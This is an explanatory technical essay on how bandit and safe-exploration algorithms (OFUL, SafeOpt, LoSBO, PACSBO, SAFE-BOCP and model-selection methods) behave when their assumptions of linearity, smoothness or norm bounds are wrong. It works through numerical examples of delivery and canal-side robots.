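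A wider class would include the truth but require more abstentions. If each of ten customers may be an instigator, a peacemaker or neither, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Enumeration then has a higher limit on abstentions than memorising all 1,024 guest lists, whereas with the narrow class it needs at most 89.

Li and colleagues also describe a less demanding precaution, which is to run learners with different assumptions side by side and abstain when they disagree. In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from an unknown point on a line, and the other assumes that it is a straight-line function of the input. After both learn that an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 8 gives 4, the first is certain that an input of 1 gives 3, and the second is certain that it gives 5/3. The combined learner abstains, receives the correct answer, 3, and discards the second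 learner. On its own, the straight-line learner would have answered 5/3 and never received the correction. The precaution required one extra abstention here, but it helps only if the learners' assumptions lead them to disagree.

### Stuck on the worse route

A false assumption can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct the assumption. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves this for OFUL, a standard algorithm that assumes rewards are linear in known features. OFUL keeps a confidence interval for the unknown weights and picks the action with the highest reward possible under weights in that interval.

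One construction has two actions and a single feature, which equals 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. For example, a robot might choose between a route with one kerb and a route with two, assuming that every kerb has the same effect on its reward. In fact the single kerb is high and the other two are low, so the one-kerb route earns −0.2 and the two-kerb route −0.1.

At first the interval for the reward per kerb includes positive values, so the robot optimistically chooses the two-kerb route. After enough trips, the estimate approaches −0.05 per kerb and the whole interval is negative, which implies that fewer kerbs are better. The robot switches to the one-kerb route, earns an average of −0.2 per trip, and concludes that two kerbs would earn −0.4, so it never goes back. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then after 10,000 one-kerb trips the 95% interval for the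 two-kerb route is about −0.40 ± 0.04, although the true value is −0.10. Compared with the two-kerb route, the robot loses an average of 0.1 per trip, or 1,000 in total, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to time.

Ghosh and colleagues stress that OFUL tolerates small deviations from linearity and gets stuck only when they are large. Whether a deviation is large depends on the difference between the actions' rewards. The best linear model for the two routes gives −0.1 per kerb, which is wrong by 0.1 for each route and ranks them in the wrong order. With two actions of this kind, the robot can get stuck only if ε, the largest error of the best linear model, is more than a third of the difference between their rewards, so a stuck robot loses less than 3ε per trip.

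Their other theorem describes a much worse failure, which affects any algorithm that achieves the best possible rate of regret on every truly linear problem. Suppose such an algorithm has 1,000 inferior actions, each of which loses nearly 1, and keeps its regret to about 10,000 over a million rounds. It then tries those actions about ten times each on average, so it tries at least one of them no more than about ten times. If that action's reward were raised until it became the best, there is some fixed chance that those few results would look the same as before, and the algorithm would neglect the best action for the rest of the run. The linear assumption is useful because it spares the agent from trying every action, but this also means the agent can miss an action that doesn't fit the assumption.

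Deviations like these occur in real data too. Ghosh and colleagues grouped records from a Yahoo search-ranking dataset into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an action. A linear model's predictions were wrong by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13. OFUL had higher regret than a standard method that ignores the features. Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity before relying on it.

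### A model that is almost right

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) study how well an agent can do if a linear model with d features predicts every reward to within ε. The agent tries actions one at a time and sees each reward without noise.

In the worst case, one action earns 1 and all the others earn 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and any two vectors are almost at right angles, with a dot product between −ε and ε. A linear model that uses the good action's vector as its weights predicts 1 for that action and a value within ε of 0 for every other, so it is never wrong by more than ε. But checking an action that earns 0 only rules out that action. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough to build such a problem, and the learner has to check at least half a million actions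 on average to find the good one.

Accepting a larger error makes the problem much easier. The table gives Lattimore and colleagues' bounds for 801 features. The lower bounds apply to the worst possible features and a sufficiently large set of actions, and the upper bound applies to any features.

| How close to the best action | Actions to check |
|---|---|
| Within 2ε | At least 36 billion |
| Within 3ε | At least 33,000 |
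| Within 5ε | At least 27 |
| Within 83ε | At most about 6,100 |

In general, a learner can get within a small multiple of ε√d with a number of checks that grows only slightly faster than d. With ten features, about 50 checks bring it within 11ε. The factor of √d arises because the learner infers most rewards from a few tested actions, and the model's errors on those actions can add up. In the example of the two routes, the robot predicted the two-kerb route from one-kerb trips and was wrong by 0.3, or 3ε.

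The agent keeps losing reward because of this error however long it runs. Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound over n rounds and k actions of order

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the usual loss incurred while learning, and its average per round shrinks towards zero. The second term stays at ε√d per round, ignoring the logarithm, which is about 0.03 for ε = 0.01 and ten features. Lattimore and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when there are about as many actions as rounds.

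In ordinary prediction, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², so having more features does not magnify ε. An agent, however, picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and the model is especially likely to have overestimated that action's reward.

Sequences of decisions are harder still. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that an agent making H decisions in a row can need a number of trial runs that grows exponentially with H, even if a linear model predicts the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d). A robot that makes 30 left-or-right choices, for instance, has about a billion possible routes. The result holds even if nothing is random and the agent knows everything except the rewards. In such a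 deterministic world, the agent needs only a polynomial number of runs if a linear model predicts the best policy's values exactly. Du and colleagues argue that almost any set of features allows a hard problem of this kind.

These are still worst cases, and the effect of a model's errors depends on which actions it gets wrong. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) assumes that the error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of the amount by which that action falls short of the best, so the model must be exact for the best action but can be further off for bad ones. Under this condition, a standard linear algorithm of the same type as OFUL still has regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The kerb model fails the condition because it is wrong about the better route. The proof also requires ρ to be small. With one feature, a million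 rounds and the other constants set to 1, it allows errors of only about 3% of each action's shortfall.

### The price of allowing for error

An obvious fix is to tell the agent how wrong its model may be. If the door robot adds an allowance of 0.05 to each end of its interval, then after 18,500 doors the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.41, and the robot still calls its operator. Calling is right for the metal doors but needlessly cautious for the wooden ones. Another million doors would not help, because more data would narrow the original interval but leave the allowance unchanged.

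*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* extends the KWIK framework to allow for approximation error. It shows that an efficient model learner still produces an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but learning can be substantially slower even for simple problems.

Allowing for error in the linear model can force the learner to abstain more often. In the navigation example, the learner deduced from two observed costs that the edge [0, 1, 1] costs exactly 2. If each cost may differ from the linear model by up to ε, the same deduction gives 2 ± 3ε. Two of the three εs come from the observed costs and one from the new edge. A learner that must be accurate to within 0.2 can still make the prediction if ε = 0.05, but has to abstain if ε = 0.1.

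Another option is to let the agent extend its model as it learns. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can reach states it did not know existed. It gives each new state the average estimated value of the states it already knows, and then learns as usual. The guarantee replaces the old assumption with a new one, that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state. The agent may underestimate a new state that is much better than average, and it starts out too optimistic about one that is much worse. This optimism is tolerable in this model because every episode starts again from the same place, but it would be a poor default for an agent that can't recover from a mistake.

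### A steeper slope and a cliff

Liaw and Plaut's trusted-region algorithm allows for some error by adding a margin for differences in reward within each bin. Both this margin and the limit on the agent's losses depend on L, the assumed maximum slope.

Suppose the agent assumes L = 1, but the true slope is 10. In a run of 500,000 steps, the trusted region still has a radius of 13.1, so the worst average loss possible there rises from about 13 to about 131. The possible differences within a bin also grow tenfold. But the agent still learns from its losses, and a single result near −130 makes it reject a bin permanently. In a run of only 100 steps, the worst loss rises from about 5 to nearly 50, which is almost half of the most the agent could earn in that time.

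The same calculation applies to Plaut and colleagues' mentor-based algorithm. In the earlier one-dimensional example, about 100 mistakes with L = 1 reduced the agent's chance of survival to 99% of the mentor's. If the true L is 10, that figure falls to about 90%, and if L is 100, it falls to about 37%.

A cliff is different because no value of L describes it. Suppose acting earns 1 up to a distance of 5 from the origin and loses 1,000,000 beyond that. The edge is well inside the trusted region, and the agent can't predict it from good results on the near side. Its first action beyond the edge loses more than it could earn in the whole run. A cliff outside the trusted region would be harmless because the agent always abstains there.

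The agent can miss a smaller drop entirely. If 1% of the inputs in a bin lose 50 and the rest earn 1, the average is 0.49, so the agent will usually keep acting throughout the bin. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that L may be unknown and that real rewards may not be smooth. Safe optimization methods depend on a similar smoothness bound.

### Gradual and sudden failure

Whether an assumption fails gradually or all at once depends on how it is false:

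| Assumption | Gradual failure | Sudden failure | Could the agent's own data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain states behave alike | They differ slightly, and each action loses at most (1 + λ)ε | A rare state is far worse than the average | Only if the agent keeps separate records |
| Rewards are linear | Every reward is within ε of the model, and the loss per step is of order ε√d | One action is far better than the model predicts | Not if the agent has stopped trying that action |
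| Rewards change by at most L per unit of distance | The slope is several times steeper, and the worst loss grows in proportion | The reward has a cliff | Yes, but only after the loss |
| The truth is in a class of yes-or-no rules | None for a single input, though few inputs may be affected | All surviving rules agree on a wrong answer | No, if labels come only after abstaining |

In a gradual failure, the loss per step is at most the size of the misspecification times some factor. This is graceful degradation, but the factor can be large, as it is with hundreds of features or a severe penalty. The loss can also recur at every step, so the total may keep growing for as long as the agent runs. Even a small risk of catastrophe per step adds up, as it did over the robot's 1,000 road crossings.

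## What happens to safe exploration when the assumed smoothness bound is wrong?

Engineers often tune a machine by trying settings on it, and some settings could wreck it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the best-known algorithm for tuning safely. It looks for good settings and avoids unsafe ones with high probability, as long as the engineer supplies a correct limit on the roughness of the unknown function that relates settings to performance.

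Suppose a delivery robot is tuning its steering on a path beside a canal. After each test drive, it records its clearance from the edge in metres. A negative clearance means a wheel went over the edge, so the safety limit is 0.

### How SafeOpt decides what to try

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ and a spread σ for every setting, including those the robot has never tried. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how alike the results of two settings should be. It is typically 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for very different ones. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the procedure:

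1. The agent starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. It calculates the interval μ ± βσ for every setting.
3. It counts a setting as safe if the lower end, μ − βσ, is above the limit. (The original version also assumes a known maximum slope, and uses it to judge the neighbours of safe settings.)
4. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, and tries the one with the widest interval.
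5. It adds the result to its data and repeats the process.

Step 3 is a confidence gate, and the fallback is to stay with settings that have already passed it.

The factor β depends on B, an assumed upper bound on the function's norm. The norm (in full, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, or RKHS norm) measures roughness relative to the kernel. If a function is a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is

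‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For example, if k = 0.9 for two similar settings, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm of only 1.03, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 4.47. Doubling a function's values also doubles its norm.

Without measurement noise, β equals B (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*). Suppose the robot has made one test drive, with a clearance of 1.09 metres, and is considering a new setting for which k = 0.917. The Gaussian process gives μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.4. With B = 2, the lower end of the interval is 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot tries the setting. With B = 3, it is 1.0 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the robot refuses.

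If the true norm is 3, the first robot may cause the failure it had ruled out. A function with this norm that fits the first drive can give a clearance as low as 1.0 − 0.4 × √(3² − 1.09²), or about −0.12 metres. The two robots have the same data, and one drives while the other doesn't only because they assume different bounds.

With noisy measurements, β is B plus a term that allows for the noise. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4. Setting β = 2 gives a 95% interval only for a single setting and a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt requires an interval that holds at every setting at once for the specific function being optimized.

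### Too small a bound, and too large a bound

To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. They drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each function and calculated the intervals with β = 2. On average, the function fell outside its interval somewhere for 27% of the datasets.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. Each function was both the score to maximise and the measure of safety, and they set the safety limit so that part of the range was unsafe. The versions that used B aimed for a failure probability of at most 1%. The last row shows LoSBO, a fix the same paper proposes.

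| Version (all figures in %) | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a safety violation, average | Runs with a safety violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| B = 20 | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was 0.859%, which is within the rate SafeOpt guarantees. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs broke the limit, about 16% of all the violations with that bound. An engineer tuning one machine faces one function and can't tell in advance whether it is the bad one.

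Doubling the bound from the correct value of 10 to 20 prevented all violations, but 68% of runs never started. Even with the correct bound, 30% never started, because the interval has to cover the worst function with a norm of 10, and the first safe setting often left too little room for an interval that wide.

The performance figures understate the harm of getting stuck. They compare the setting the algorithm rated best with the best possible setting, both measured from the safety limit. The researchers picked each starting point from the safe stretch around the function's peak, so a run that never moved could still score well. An engineer whose only known safe setting performs poorly would lose more by getting stuck.

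The kernel can be wrong as well as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the true norm but a kernel with four times the correct length scale, so it treated distant settings as too similar. This also caused safety violations.

### Why engineers cannot work out the bound

Mathematicians have several formulas for the norm. One treats it as a kind of energy in which rapid oscillations count heavily, and others calculate it from the function's values at many points. Fiedler and colleagues examined these formulas and found none that gives a value for the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. For example, an engineer may know how far the robot swerves for each degree of steering, but this doesn't determine the norm.

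A conservative bound on the norm is hard to choose by intuition because the norm depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, calculate norms for some simple functions under three kernels from the same family. The sine wave sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 under the first, 21.2 under the second and 64.7 under the third, so a seemingly technical choice can change the norm by a factor of about 14.

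The roughest parts of the function may also lie where the agent must not go. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size if a = 0.9999, but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. Because such a small change in a can make the system unstable, the norm near this border is very large, but trials well inside the stable region would give little sign of it.

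Engineers can't find B by trial and error either, because the trials would also have to be safe. Fixed values of β have worked in published robot experiments. But an engineer who raises β after each accident until the accidents stop is relying on the very accidents that safe exploration is meant to prevent.

In control engineering, each trial means running a real controller on a real plant, where a bad setting can make the whole system unstable. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if their safety depends on a bound on the norm.

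This matters because SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, a technique engineers use widely that chooses each new experiment with a statistical model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware, though not all of them used safe versions. New safe methods still take the norm as given. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes a known upper bound on it, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the norm itself is known.

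### Using a slope instead of a norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It assumes that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and that no measurement is wrong by more than E. If an earlier trial at distance d gave a measurement y, a new setting counts as safe when

y − E − Ld ≥ h,

where h is the safety limit. The proof takes one line. The true value at the earlier setting was at least y − E, and it can fall by at most Ld on the way to the new one.

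If the robot measures a clearance of 1.09 metres, with E = 0.05 and L = 2, it may change its setting by up to (1.09 − 0.05)/2 = 0.52 units. The safety guarantee is certain if both assumptions hold, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad choice of kernel or β can now only slow the search down. In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations with β = 2, the value that led to violations in SafeOpt. It also found better settings than SafeOpt did with the correct norm, because it didn't need such wide intervals.

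In these tests, however, L was correct because Fiedler and colleagues measured each function's steepest slope on a fine grid and added 10%. The tests therefore show that LoSBO works well when L is right, but not what happens when L is wrong. If the true slope beside the canal is 4 instead of 2, the clearance after a change of 0.52 units could be as low as 1.04 − 4 × 0.52 = −1.04 metres.

The argument for LoSBO is that engineers are more likely to get L right. L limits the slope, which has a plain physical meaning, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from known physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. Estimating it by experiment also requires trials, which have to be safe before the estimate is available.

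Near the edge of the safe set, the robot may drive safely but measure a negative clearance because of noise, and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled the noise limit E in their experiments to avoid such false alarms. They have no proof that LoSBO always explores enough, and suspect that it doesn't on some unusual functions, although they never came across one.

### Estimating the norm from data

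Another approach keeps B but lets the agent estimate it. However, data normally provide only a lower bound on the true function's norm. The agent can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through a set of exact measurements, and the true function's norm can't be smaller. But the true function may have bumps between the measurements, so the agent can prove from data that B is too small but not that it is large enough.

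*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) fills this gap with random functions. Its algorithm trains a small neural network to predict the norm from the data so far. It then generates thousands of random functions that fit the recorded trials, calculates their norms, and checks that B is at least their average plus a margin for sampling error. More trials constrain the random functions more tightly, so the required bound falls. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound fell from 5.71 after five trials to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

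PACSBO replaces a known B with the assumption that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of such random functions. The developer decides how much these functions can vary, so a poor choice can make the assumption false. In one test, the researchers deliberately used random functions that varied too little for a true norm of 2. The theorem offered no real protection in this case, but PACSBO stayed safe because the neural network's prediction was still reasonable. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried an unsafe setting.

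The 2025 method from Tokmak and colleagues uses a stricter rule. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, discards those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. With the paper's settings, it may discard about 78 functions. The theorem then gives 99% confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. With a 1% allowance for noise, the probability that a whole run is safe is at least 0.90 × 0.99, or 89%. This guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99%, which holds when B is correct.

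The method did better than this guarantee requires, underestimating the norm only twice across 200 test functions with norms from 1 to 10. But the researchers built these functions from random sums of kernels, much as the method builds its own, so the test favoured the assumption.

They also trained controllers for six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, and then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind. The method improved the controllers on all six tasks without a safety violation. SafeOpt often failed with a small B, sometimes crashing the lander, and with a large B it mostly explored too little or stopped early. On a real pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, the new method found a much better controller in 30 trials, all of them safe.

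Part of this success came from estimating separate norms for small regions around each trial, so that a distant rough patch need not limit exploration where the function is smooth. Using small regions also let the method search over up to eight settings at once, where SafeOpt's grid became too coarse to explore.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption is strong. It requires the norms of the true function and the random functions to come from the same probability distribution, as if the developer could sample from whatever process produced the true function.

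In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) make this kind of assumption openly and drop the norm. The developer specifies a random process that could have produced the true function. The algorithm draws many functions from it, adjusts each to fit the data, and takes the lowest and highest values at each setting as its interval. With 100 settings, two unknown functions and a 10% allowed failure rate, it needs more than 4,000 draws.

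This approach can handle a cliff as long as the developer's random process produces cliffs. It tuned a real pendulum over 20 trials without a violation. According to the paper, guarantees of this kind treat the true function as random, so they don't protect against the worst case. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiment, the average violation rate was below 1%, but on one function more than 13% of runs failed.

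Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the norm by extrapolation. They measure a function on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the smoothest fit each time, and use how quickly these norms level off to estimate the value for an infinitely fine grid. In 15 of the 16 cases where they could calculate the exact norm, their estimated upper bound was high enough. In the other, it was about 0.002% too low.

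But the method requires exact measurements at up to 513 points for one setting and 6,561 for two, and every measurement has to be safe. This is possible when the function is a slow computer program that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation. A robot beside a canal can't use the method, because it would have to drive at the settings it is trying to avoid.

### Adjusting the interval after a violation

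Zhang and colleagues avoid assumptions about the safety function by accepting some violations. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, adapts online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals according to how often they have been wrong. The engineer chooses a tolerable violation rate α over T trials, and the method adjusts β as results come in.

It keeps a running score, Δ, of how far violations have exceeded a target rate. After each trial,

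new Δ = old Δ + η × (error − target),

where the error is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and η controls how strongly the method reacts. The target is slightly stricter than α. A higher Δ leads to a higher β, and if Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite, so the agent can use only the settings it knew to be safe at the start.

Suppose T = 50, α = 0.3 and η = 2, and the score starts at 0. The paper's formula gives a target of 0.276. At first β is 0, so the robot relies on its estimate with no margin. If the first drive is unsafe, the score rises to 1.45 and the robot returns to its original safe settings. After one safe drive, the score falls to 0.90 and β to 1.64. After a second safe drive β is 0.45, and after a third it is back to 0.

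Zhang and colleagues prove that, without measurement noise, at most a fraction α of the trials will be unsafe, whatever the shape of the safety function. In this example, that allows 15 unsafe drives out of 50. With noise, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires a known bound on how often large measurement errors occur. The method then counts a trial as a violation unless its measurement clears the safety limit by a margin.

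In simulations with a wrong kernel and a target violation rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the target throughout, whereas SafeOpt exceeded it for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP also found a better setting, reaching 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a large enough B, it had no violations, so it is still the safer method if its assumptions are true.

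Two tests used more realistic problems. In one, the algorithms recommended films to ten people, and any rating below four out of five counted as unsafe. SafeOpt with a guessed B of 3 made unsafe recommendations despite its target of zero, while SAFE-BOCP kept unsafe recommendations to the rates the researchers had chosen. In the other, the algorithms tuned the temperature and acidity of a simulated chemical reactor. SafeOpt met its safety requirement there only when measurements were very noisy, because the noise widened its intervals enough to make up for the wrong assumption.

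Some safety violations do no lasting harm, such as a few bad film recommendations or a fall from which a robot can get up. In such cases, Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that tolerate more violations than SafeOpt does, since a few crashes may lead to a better result. But SAFE-BOCP corrects its intervals only after a violation, and its guarantee doesn't cover a target violation rate of zero. If a robot's first unsafe drive puts it in a canal, it has no later trials in which to lower that rate.

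## Can an agent notice that its assumptions have failed and lose only a little?

For bandit algorithms, losing only a little has a precise meaning. An algorithm degrades gracefully if its regret is at most the usual amount plus a term proportional to ε, the size of the misspecification. If rewards are nearly linear in d features, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order

d√T + ε√d·T,

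ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the bound from Lattimore and colleagues in a form that holds for any number of actions. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, call its second term the price of misspecification. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the terms are:

| Rounds | Learning, d√T | Misspecification, ε√d·T | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
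| 10,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 3,162 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 31,623 | 0.04 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 3,162,278 | 0.03 |

The second term overtakes the first at T = d/ε², which is 100,000 rounds here. After that, more data hardly helps. With ε = 0.001, the crossover would come at 10 million rounds.

In this bound, ε is the model's largest error on any action. Foster and colleagues replace it with a kind of average over rounds (the root mean square of the largest error among the available actions). If the model is exact in 99% of rounds and wrong by 0.1 in the rest, this average is 0.1 × √0.01 = 0.01, so the second term is ten times smaller. This improves the guarantee on total reward, but a rare error barely changes the bound, so the bound offers little protection against a catastrophe.

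### Widening the intervals

If the developer knows ε, the agent can widen its intervals to allow for it, as the door robot did. A linear learner's estimate for a new action is a weighted sum of the rewards it has seen. If each of those rewards may differ from the linear model by up to ε, the estimate may be off by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Lattimore and colleagues add this amount to OFUL's interval and prove that the resulting regret has the graceful form above.

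They also give an example in which the ordinary version fails. Suppose a delivery robot predicts its reward for a job from the load's weight and bulk. The best linear model gives +0.5 per unit of weight and −0.5 per unit of bulk, with ε = 0.1. For the first 500,000 rounds the robot has no choice of load and alternates between one with 0.1 units of weight and one with 0.1 units of bulk. The model predicts rewards of 0.05 and −0.05, but the true rewards are −0.05 and 0.05, so the robot learns both coefficients with the wrong sign.

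For the next 500,000 rounds, the robot can take a job with 2 units of weight and 1 of bulk, which earns 0.5, or stay at the depot, which earns 0. It estimates that the job would earn −0.5. Even with the usual margin of 0.37, the upper end of its interval is below zero, so it stays at the depot every time. It learns nothing from staying, so it loses 0.5 per round until the end of the run. The same thing happens with a much smaller ε if the run is long enough, so this failure isn't graceful. The wider interval adds another 3.0 to the margin, so the robot takes the job.

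OFUL acts on the upper end of its confidence interval, so widening the interval makes it explore more. A confidence gate that uses the lower end would become more cautious. In this example, the lower end falls from about −0.9 to −3.9, and a robot with such a gate would need a mentor to find out that the job is worth taking.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies choices in which each round's circumstances depend on the previous round's. It also bounds regret with a separate term for ε, and knowing ε removes a factor of log T from that term. But developers seldom know ε, and if they guess too low, the widened interval can fail in the same way as the ordinary one.

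### Testing the assumption first

The linearity test that Ghosh and colleagues propose is part of an algorithm called Robust Linear Bandit (RLB), which works as follows:

1. The agent picks d + 1 actions and tries each one k times.
2. It fits a linear model to the results for the first d actions.
3. It uses the model to calculate an interval for the reward of the last action.
4. It calculates a second interval for that action directly from its k results.
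5. If the intervals overlap, the agent uses OFUL for the rest of the run. Otherwise it switches to UCB, a standard method that ignores the features and learns about each action separately.

The switch is not an abstention, since the agent keeps choosing its own actions but stops relying on the linear model.

The robot stuck on the one-kerb route earns −0.2 per trip, while the two-kerb route would earn it −0.1. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then after 100 trips on each route the linear model typically predicts a reward between −0.79 and −0.01 for the two-kerb route, and the measured interval is −0.30 to 0.10. These overlap, so the robot would wrongly accept the model. After 1,000 trips on each, the intervals are about −0.52 to −0.28 and −0.16 to −0.04. They no longer overlap, so the robot switches to UCB. The test loses about 100 in reward from the trips on the worse route,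 but a robot that stays stuck loses that much every 1,000 trips.

Ghosh and colleagues tested RLB on simulated problems with 1,000 actions and 20 features, trying each of 21 actions 50 times. RLB chose the right method with an error rate of 0.0001, both when rewards were linear and when they were not. But when rewards were not linear, every action deviated from the linear model by more than 2, although the researchers drew the original rewards from between 0 and 1. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the deviation, so detecting a deviation of 0.1 would take far more trials than detecting one of 2.

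On the Yahoo search-ranking data, with 500 actions and 50 features, 70 trials per action were enough for RLB to choose UCB. Testing took 3,570 rounds, during which regret was high. With only 10 trials per action, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and RLB chose OFUL and had high regret for the rest of the run. UCB's regret bound is of order √(NT) for N actions over T rounds, while OFUL's is of order d√T for d features. Here √N is about 22 and d is 50, so UCB's bound is lower even if rewards are perfectly linear, ignoring constants. The features could therefore do little to reduce regret in this experiment, and a developer could have chosen UCB without a test.

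### Letting several learners compete

Foster and colleagues' method needs neither ε nor a separate test. For a run of a million rounds, it sets up 13 copies of a learning algorithm, tuned to misspecification levels of 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on, each about 2.7 times smaller than the last. Copies tuned to higher levels spread their choices more widely. In each round, a master algorithm picks a copy at random, that copy chooses the action, and the master adjusts its probabilities of picking each copy based on the result.

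A copy learns only when the master picks it, so a well-tuned copy that starts badly may get too little data to recover. Each copy therefore gives more weight to observations from rounds in which the master was unlikely to pick that copy, and the master's rule compensates for the extra variability this causes. Foster and colleagues prove that the method achieves the graceful bound without knowing ε, which Lattimore and colleagues had left as an open problem.

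Foster and colleagues' agent shifts towards whichever copy earns more, but it doesn't learn ε, so it can't report how wrong its model is. They note that estimating ε does not appear possible without knowing the true average rewards.

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) includes an explicit test for failed assumptions. Each learner has a stated limit on its regret, which may be false. In each round, the method runs the learner whose stated limit is lowest, given the number of rounds that learner has already run. This keeps the limits roughly equal. The method then checks whether the learners' results contradict each other.

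Suppose learner A uses the kerb model and has a stated limit on lost reward, relative to the best policy, of 2√n after n trips. Learner B ignores kerbs and has a limit of 4√n. Both limits are 200 once A has made 10,000 trips and B has made 2,500. At that point A has earned an average of −0.20 per trip and B −0.11. If A's limit is true, the best policy can average at most −0.20 + 200/10,000 = −0.18 per trip, or −0.16 with a 95% margin. But B's results, less a 95% margin of 0.04, imply that the best policy averages at least −0.15. A's limit must therefore be false, and the method eliminates A. By then A has lost about 1,000 in reward, five times its limit.

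Pacchiano and colleagues assume that at least one learner's stated limit is true. With M learners tuned to different values of ε, total regret can then be about M times that of the best valid learner. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) compares learners without stated limits, by sampling from the current posterior over their performance. In its experiments, having one learner with sound assumptions helped the method recover from a wrong prior.

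Adapting to an unknown ε is harder if the agent must also certify its answers. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that, for the task of finding every action close to the best, a linear model that may be wrong is no more useful than no model unless there is an upper limit on its error. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result, because their bound limits the total loss after the fact, and its size depends on an ε that the agent never learns. An agent with a confidence gate has to decide before each action whether that action is good enough, so it still needs a known limit on the error.

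### Errors that do no lasting harm

The term ε√d·T assumes that the model may be equally wrong about every action. The gap-adjusted condition from the 2023 work by Liu, Yin and Wang instead limits the error for each action to a fraction ρ of that action's shortfall from the best one. For example, if the best route earns 0.9 and another earns 0.5, ρ = 0.3 allows an error of up to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the worse route. The model would then value that route between 0.38 and 0.62, well below 0.9. With the same ρ, an action that loses 1,000 would be valued at about −700 at best.

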